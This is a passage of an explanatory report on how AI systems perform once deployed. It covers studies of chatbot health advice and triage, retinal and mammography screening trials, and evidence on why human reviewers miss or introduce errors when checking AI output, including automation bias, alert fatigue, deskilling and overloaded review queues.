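GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversation with users than when given the full text, because users left things out or it misread what they wrote. Users then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 31 points less often than GPT-4o had mentioned one. So in at least 47% of the conversations where GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer did not include one.

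Users had trouble choosing among the suggestions. Conversations with the three models produced an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34% were correct. Users wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random. Trained clinicians also have difficulty with AI advice, but they can check it against what they know.

### What went wrong in the conversations

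Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the transcripts by hand, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Users added symptoms later in seven of the 16, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the model never received the missing facts. One participant, whose scenario was about gallstones, asked about severe stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

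The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, a model gave an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in the UK.

GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reproduces their messages. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One user called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that user to go to the emergency room.

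Sudden onset is a recognised warning sign of such a bleed, so GPT-4o's reaction to it was not random. A doctor would also react to it, but would have asked the first user how the headache began, which GPT-4o did not do. Even without that fact, its advice was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis.

### Benchmarks and simulated patients

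Bean and colleagues tested two cheaper ways to find such problems than recruiting 1,298 people. On the same models and scenarios, neither method predicted how real users would do.

One was an exam made up of 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. MedQA is a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores on the questions about a condition were largely unrelated to how well users did on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

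The other method replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only two or three points better at choosing what to do. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' results and those of real users.

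The simulation probably fails because a language model that has the scenario in its input describes the symptoms fluently and fairly completely, while real users forget, guess at what matters and ask narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One participant held back a symptom to test whether the model's suggestion was right.

### Newer models

Participants used the models between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. A spokesperson told the New York Times that current models are much better at health questions and that ChatGPT is now about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The Decoder adds that the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and did not use the companies' own chat products, which come with standing instructions on how to respond.

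Whether better models would remove the gap depends on its cause. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about five points. GPT-4o alone chose the right course of action only 64.7% of the time, which leaves more room for improvement. Most of the loss, however, occurred in the conversation. A newer model can reduce that loss by asking better questions and making its main recommendation hard to miss. OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions suggests some progress in asking better questions.

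Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested how July 2026 models handle a vague opening by sending four scripted conversations to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, but often in the same message as the advice, and a patient who feels ill may stop reading before reaching them.

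Models that ask questions can also miss the decisive fact. In one script, a patient who was vomiting suspected food poisoning. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask about urgency before advising, the early self-care advice disappeared from all 12 conversations, but still only one model asked about illness or medicines. The test used only four scripts and no real patients, so the counts show that the problem persists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

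Studies with real users also suggest that conversation design matters a great deal. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of five ways of prompting a model to assess their symptoms. Accuracy was about 28% higher, on average, when the model led the interview than when users decided what to tell it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had 802 US adults prepare for a medical appointment with either a structured assistant or a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians and users both rated the structured assistant higher. But the two groups' ratings of the conversations were not significantly correlated, so a company that collects only clinicians' ratings can't tell from them how useful patients find its chatbot.

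Asking more questions has a downside for users. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a Google prototype that opened with a clarifying question in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for an ordinary chatbot. Participants found the prototype's answers more helpful and better suited to their situation, but showed no clear preference between the two for a future search.

Doctors have also begun to test such systems on patients under supervision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians who watched every chat never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and provides little evidence about how such a system would perform with unsupervised patients at home.

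None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison, in which people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine. The closest is a Chinese trial in which 6,360 people used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine to assess common illnesses. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives a completion date of 1 July 2025, but no results seem to be public. Newer chatbots, especially those that interview the user, have very likely narrowed the gap, but it is unknown by how much.

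### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A test without real users can also make a model look worse than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested how well it judged how urgently patients needed care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each run in 16 variations. The variations changed the patient's race or gender, for example, or added a relative who played down the symptoms.

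ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary in 52% of the emergencies. Healthcare Brew reports that it also told 64% of patients who only needed rest at home to do something more, such as book an appointment. OpenAI replied that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers had already argued that a chatbot is unlikely to do better with real patients, because their scenarios contained clean clinical information and real patients give incomplete accounts.

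Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the test itself in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The test's prompts required one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and prohibited clarifying questions. Only four of the 60 scenarios had D as their sole correct answer, two describing an asthma attack and two describing ketoacidosis. Each had 16 variations, and ChatGPT Health's answers were too low in 33 of the resulting 64 cases (the 52%). These were 28 of the 32 asthma cases and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases. A physician who audited some of the newer results did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

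In March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues published an experiment that tested five other models on their own asthma case. When the models had to choose a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right in every attempt under both formats. For three of the five models, the forced choice therefore caused a failure that did not occur in their ordinary answers.

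The effect did not hold in general. The researchers later tested six models on the 60 original scenarios, varying the wording and the answer format separately. They used only the basic version of each scenario, without the 16 variations.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
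| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text scored worse, so the paper's revised version makes a narrower claim than the March one. But the high under-triage rate for free text should be interpreted cautiously. Every answer counted as a miss advised the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day, and many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scale has no letter for "today, or the emergency department if your glucose is high", so the two language models that graded the answers recorded them as C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Because each format produced a new answer, the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

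OpenAI's objection is therefore partly right. The 52% comes from two diagnoses and one answer format, so it shouldn't be applied to emergencies in general. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it is safe. The ban on questions probably made the chatbot look worse than it would in a real conversation, but the complete, orderly descriptions probably made it look better, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

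The argument about letters also has less bearing on findings about ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which is supposed to show a crisis line when a user may be suicidal. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, according to Healthcare Brew. Mount Sinai found that it appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk than for those who described how they would harm themselves.

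### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Trained staff can also supply poor input, including poor photographs. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a field study of the company's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In earlier tests, the model had matched specialists, with a sensitivity and specificity above 90%. Nurses at 11 Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the images. Patients had waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the model could return a result in minutes.

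Google designed the model to reject images too poor to assess. Of 1,838 images in the first six months, it rejected 393, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken fully, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. Rejecting them avoids some of the errors that Mirugwe describes in northern India, but it leaves patients without a result. If each patient needs one photograph of each eye and 21% of photographs are rejected, between 21% and 42% of patients will lack a complete result unless the nurse tries again. The exact share depends on how often both of a patient's photographs are rejected.

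Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease themselves. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting, since an upload could take 60 to 90 seconds. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 people that day instead of 200. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist could look at a rejected image before anyone sent the patient to hospital.

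The model remained in use and performed well in a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4% and its specificity was 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who read the same photographs. The clinics still referred 31.5% of patients, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. In October 2024, Google announced that it had licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, aiming to provide six million screenings over ten years.

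## Why human reviewers miss errors they are meant to catch

Many deployers have a person check a model's output before anyone acts on it. This reviewer determines the catch rate in the formula for expected harm. A qualified reviewer who looks at every case can still miss most of the errors, although deployers often expect such a reviewer to have a high catch rate. Too heavy a caseload makes reviewers miss more, but they can miss most errors even when they have plenty of time.

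### What a review adds and takes away

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The deployer expects the reviewer to catch 80% of the errors, which would leave 10. The reviewer actually catches 40%, which leaves 30, and also replaces 19 of the 950 correct outputs with wrong ones, bringing the total to 49 errors.

| | AI errors left | Errors the reviewer adds | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
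| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Review as planned | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Review in practice | 30 | 19 | 49 |

The deployer has paid for 1,000 reviews that reduced the total number of errors by one. Reviewers caught 20 of the AI's errors but wrongly overruled 19 of its 950 correct outputs. That is only 2% of the correct outputs, but there were 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so the new errors almost cancelled out the ones caught. The catch rate alone doesn't show this because it counts only what happens to the AI's errors.

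A better model can make the same review harmful. If the next version makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer behaves as before, the reviewer will catch 4 of them and add about 20 new ones. That leaves about 26 errors, compared with 10 without review.

These totals give every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally bad. If a missed error costs $1,000 and a wrongly overruled output costs $50 to redo, the review in the table saves about $19,000. A deployer therefore needs to know both rates and both costs.

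Experts sometimes overrule correct AI outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even when the AI's suggestion was also correct.

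### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with the evidence or one's own judgement. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of it in aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained it as a problem of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling. This is often sensible, because a reviewer who accepts every output of a model that is 95% accurate will be right 95% of the time. But that reviewer will miss the 5% of outputs that are wrong, which are the ones the deployer wanted them to catch.

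Researchers can measure the effect by giving people deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because that difference is an average over all six cases, the loss in the three cases with planted errors was about 28 points if the errors did no harm in the other three.

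Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. Both groups had AI advice, so the doctors whose advice contained planted errors also went without correct answers that the other group received. The trial had no group working without AI, so its results can't separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of lacking correct advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined whether doctors who repeat an AI's error would have made it anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and could see an AI's suggestions in a randomly chosen portion of them. In the rest, the AI still produced suggestions, but they were hidden from the doctor. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations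 if they saw it and 38.8% if they did not. The 17-point gap was not statistically significant in such a small study. Taken at face value, it suggests that doctors would have made about two thirds of these shared errors without the AI. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

The amount of harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathologists estimate whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they abandoned their own view for the AI's, correcting 29 errors and creating 38. Time pressure did not make them do this more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much better result from a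 randomised crossover trial. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

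A reviewer's own observations can also seem to confirm the AI's error. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave these patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. The doctors' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought it was made no difference.

Telling doctors which outputs to doubt seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 doctors trained in AI, who received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light gives doctors new information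 as well as a reminder to be careful. It would stay green for any error that all the models shared.

### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

Planting errors in half the recommendations makes a trial practical, but few deployed models are wrong that often. People find rare things harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searchers who rarely find anything give up sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there". If a model has a 1% error rate, its reviewer has a 37% chance of encountering no errors in 100 cases. If the same effect applies to checking AI output, reviewers in deployment will catch a smaller share of errors than doctors do in these trials.

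Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to alerts that comes from receiving too many of them. When most alerts are wrong, staff learn to dismiss them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but staff may dismiss an important alert just as quickly. In a 2017 study of reminders in US primary care, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same patient visit.

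If checking one alert takes five minutes, finding one true case takes an average of five minutes divided by the model's positive predictive value (PPV). The second Epic sepsis model at Michigan had a PPV of 13% per visit and 2% per prediction. Finding one true case takes 38 minutes at 13% and more than four hours at 2%. Staff with other patients to see will probably stop checking carefully well before that.

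### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Psychologists call this anchoring. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own. Average scores on difficult cases were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, the trial is much better evidence of how well each order lets doctors benefit from good advice than of how well it protects them from bad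 advice.

The study also revealed a flaw in having doctors answer before consulting the AI. These doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An AI that has read the reviewer's opinion may agree with it, and the reviewer will take this as confirmation.

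Reviewers who decide before seeing an AI's answer may still abandon a correct one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. In 48 cases the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the correct answer. The net effect was still clearly positive, because the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right ones to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

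### Missing information and missing authority

Reviewers can't catch some errors because they aren't shown the information that would reveal them. If an agent proposes to pay an invoice, and the reviewer sees the amount and the agent's reason but not the invoice, even a careful reviewer can't tell whether the agent misread the figure. If 20 of 50 errors are like this, a perfect reviewer can catch at most 60%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

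Showing the AI's sources is meant to solve this problem but sometimes makes it worse. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. Among doctors who had answered correctly when the AI was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they saw no support for the AI's, but only 8 of 23 did if they believed a source supported it. The counts are small, and the study did not assign sources at random. The wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have come from harder questions, on which the doctors were less certain to begin with. Still, checking that a source agrees with an answer is easier than checking that the answer is right for the patient, and reviewers who have done only the easier check may think they have confirmed the answer.

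A reviewer who finds an error also needs the power to act on it. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and did not decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, staff who regularly disagreed with the algorithm would have missed their target, so most would have had a reason to agree with it. Reviewers face a milder form of this pressure wherever accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation.

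### Cases that both find hard

Deployers often estimate what share of an AI's errors a reviewer will catch from the reviewer's accuracy when working alone. That estimate is too high if the AI and the reviewer struggle with the same cases. The Spanish doctors, for example, made the same errors as the AI without having seen them.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard. A reviewer working alone gets all the easy cases and half the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 90%. The AI makes 50 errors, 10 on easy cases and 40 on hard ones. The reviewer will catch all 10 errors on easy cases but only 20 of the 40 on hard ones, or 60% of the total, even when paying full attention and not influenced by the AI's opinion.

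The same problem affects systems that send only uncertain cases to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for deciding when an AI agent is reliable enough to deploy. They calculate the reliability of the whole system as a weighted average:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of review

If a company accepts a system's answers in 70% of cases, with 80% accuracy, and reviewers resolve 90% of the remaining cases correctly, overall accuracy is 83%. If the cases sent to reviewers are harder than usual and they resolve only 60% correctly, overall accuracy falls to 74%, below the 80% for the accepted cases alone. In their test on 750 clinical audit questions, Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, a reviewer success rate of 90%. They acknowledge that this rate may depend on which cases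 the system sends for review, and they calculate how low it could fall before an agent no longer qualified, which gives a deployer a specific figure to test against.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

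AI usually improves people's performance, but adding a person to a good AI often doesn't improve on the AI alone. In the meta-analysis, when people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues found both results in one set of experiments included in the meta-analysis, using the same type of display and equally accurate AI.

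| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that how well people can tell a model's good answers from its bad ones depends on how good they are at the task themselves. This is a problem for deployers because, as a model improves, it will more often be better at the task than the person reviewing it.

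Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images. That gain could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 comparisons. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better results in studies that told participants afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results in studies that didn't. The pattern is tentative because no experiment had varied feedback to test it, but many reviewers at work never learn which of their decisions were wrong.

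Results varied greatly between the experiments behind these averages, and most of the experiments predate today's language models. The averages also provide little evidence about better ways of organising the work, because in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those combinations gained 0.22 on average, but that figure is based on just four comparisons.

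### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Reviewers may also get worse at the task if a machine regularly does part of it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4%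 of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Doctors who expect help may search less carefully when it is absent, and Budzyń and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the decline. But nobody assigned doctors to use AI or not, and the centres became busier during the study. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said the heavier workload could itself explain the decline (comments republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

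There is reason for caution, because doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found unaided earlier. Either they had lost so much skill in three months that AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed in ways the adjustment did not account for. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

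Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a different AI system. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but once it was removed, their rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was no better or worse than before they had it.

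The Norwegian study's measurements were planned in advance, but it too lacked a comparison group. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a modest loss of skill but not one as large as in Poland, although the two studies counted different things. The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without AI, which might encourage more reliance on it than removing it altogether would. Together, the studies make a large, rapid loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. They can't rule out a slow loss, or that doctors who train with AI from the start fail to learn the skill.

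### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Laws and official policies often require a person to supervise a risky algorithm. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The requirement then does harm by reassuring the public and letting an agency adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable without supervision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who made the final decision.

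A fatal accident in Arizona shows how blame can move in this way. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, as well as Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

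Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. He does not propose letting algorithms run without people. His proposal would require more than the oversight article of the EU AI Act, under which reviewers should be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Human oversight can also serve purposes besides catching errors. A person who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to an official who can listen and change the decision, even if the official is no more accurate than the algorithm. This is a good reason to have an official who hears appeals, but a weaker reason to have one who approves 200 files a day without meeting anybody.

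Other scholars accept Green's evidence and try to specify when oversight would work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that overseers need the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, control over their own attention and suitable intentions. Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should distrust human overseers as much as they distrust the AI, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve. Neither proposal comes with trials showing how many more errors overseers would catch.

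Evidence since 2022 partly supports Green's premise that people cannot oversee AI. Trained doctors do follow bad advice, but those in Chanda and colleagues' study corrected nearly five errors for each one they introduced, so the premise is too strong. His demand for evidence is still justified, because results differ so much between tasks that a deployer can't infer its own catch rate from someone else's.

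### Dividing the work in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard practice or to a system in which an AI first gave each examination a risk score. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

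| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise their number by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The number was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the reduction may be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

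Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. If the baseline was two readings per examination, the average fell to about 1.12, which implies that roughly one examination in eight had a second reader.

Several features of the design avoid the problems of ordinary review. A radiologist still examined every mammogram for cancer rather than just approving the AI's verdict, so a low risk score did not end the search. A second radiologist read the highest-scoring examinations, where cancer was more common and another opinion was more likely to matter. Radiologists saw the AI's marks and may well have relied on them too much at times, but the trial counted cancers that emerged later, so its results include any harm from this. The trial also compared the whole arrangement with the one it would replace, which few studies of human review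 do.

Higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean better health. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a gain of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. A later screening would have found some of the other 65, and finding them sooner may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up can't show how many. The saving in work also depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram, since a clinic that uses one reader has no second reading to reassign.

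## When the work of oversight outgrows the people doing it

In the Swedish trial, the AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do. Many deployments instead add to reviewers' work, because a model can produce alerts, requests or drafts far faster than an organisation can hire people to check them. Oversight capacity is the number of cases the available reviewers can properly check in a given time. A pilot rarely reveals a shortage of capacity, since it has few cases and its reviewers have time to spare. The shortage appears later, as volume grows or on one unusual day.

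### How delay grows as reviewers get busier

The mathematics of waiting lines began in the early twentieth century, when the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how many lines and operators a telephone exchange needed. The same model fits a team of reviewers. If λ (lambda) requests for review arrive in a given period and each of c reviewers can handle μ (mu) requests, the team's capacity is cμ and its load is λ ÷ (cμ).

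Suppose a check takes three minutes on average, so one reviewer can handle 20 an hour, and 18 requests arrive each hour. The load is 90%. The reviewer is idle for six minutes in every hour, so a manager might expect hardly any delay. But requests arrive in clusters, some take much longer than three minutes, and the reviewer can't save up idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one. If arrivals and handling times are both random, the average wait for a single reviewer is

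average wait = average handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

At 90% load, that is 3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 27 minutes.

| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 1 second |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 29 minutes |

Ten reviewers at the same load receive ten times as many requests as one reviewer but still respond much faster, because one of them is usually about to become free. Their delays also climb steeply, but only when they are closer to full load. Small changes in workload can therefore have large effects. If a manager sees that a lone reviewer is idle a fifth of the time and assigns 20% more cases, the load rises from 80% to 96% and the average wait from 12 minutes to 72. These figures assume that handling times vary widely. If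 every check took exactly three minutes, the lone reviewer's waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

When reviewer utilisation exceeds 100%, the queue grows by λ − cμ in every period, where λ is the number of cases arriving, c is the number of reviewers and μ is the number of cases each can review. Then cases wait and the answers come late, or reviewers hurry and catch fewer errors, or the organisation drops the check and catches none.

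### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on many main roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could also send staff a request to confirm their choice, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some replies came late, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

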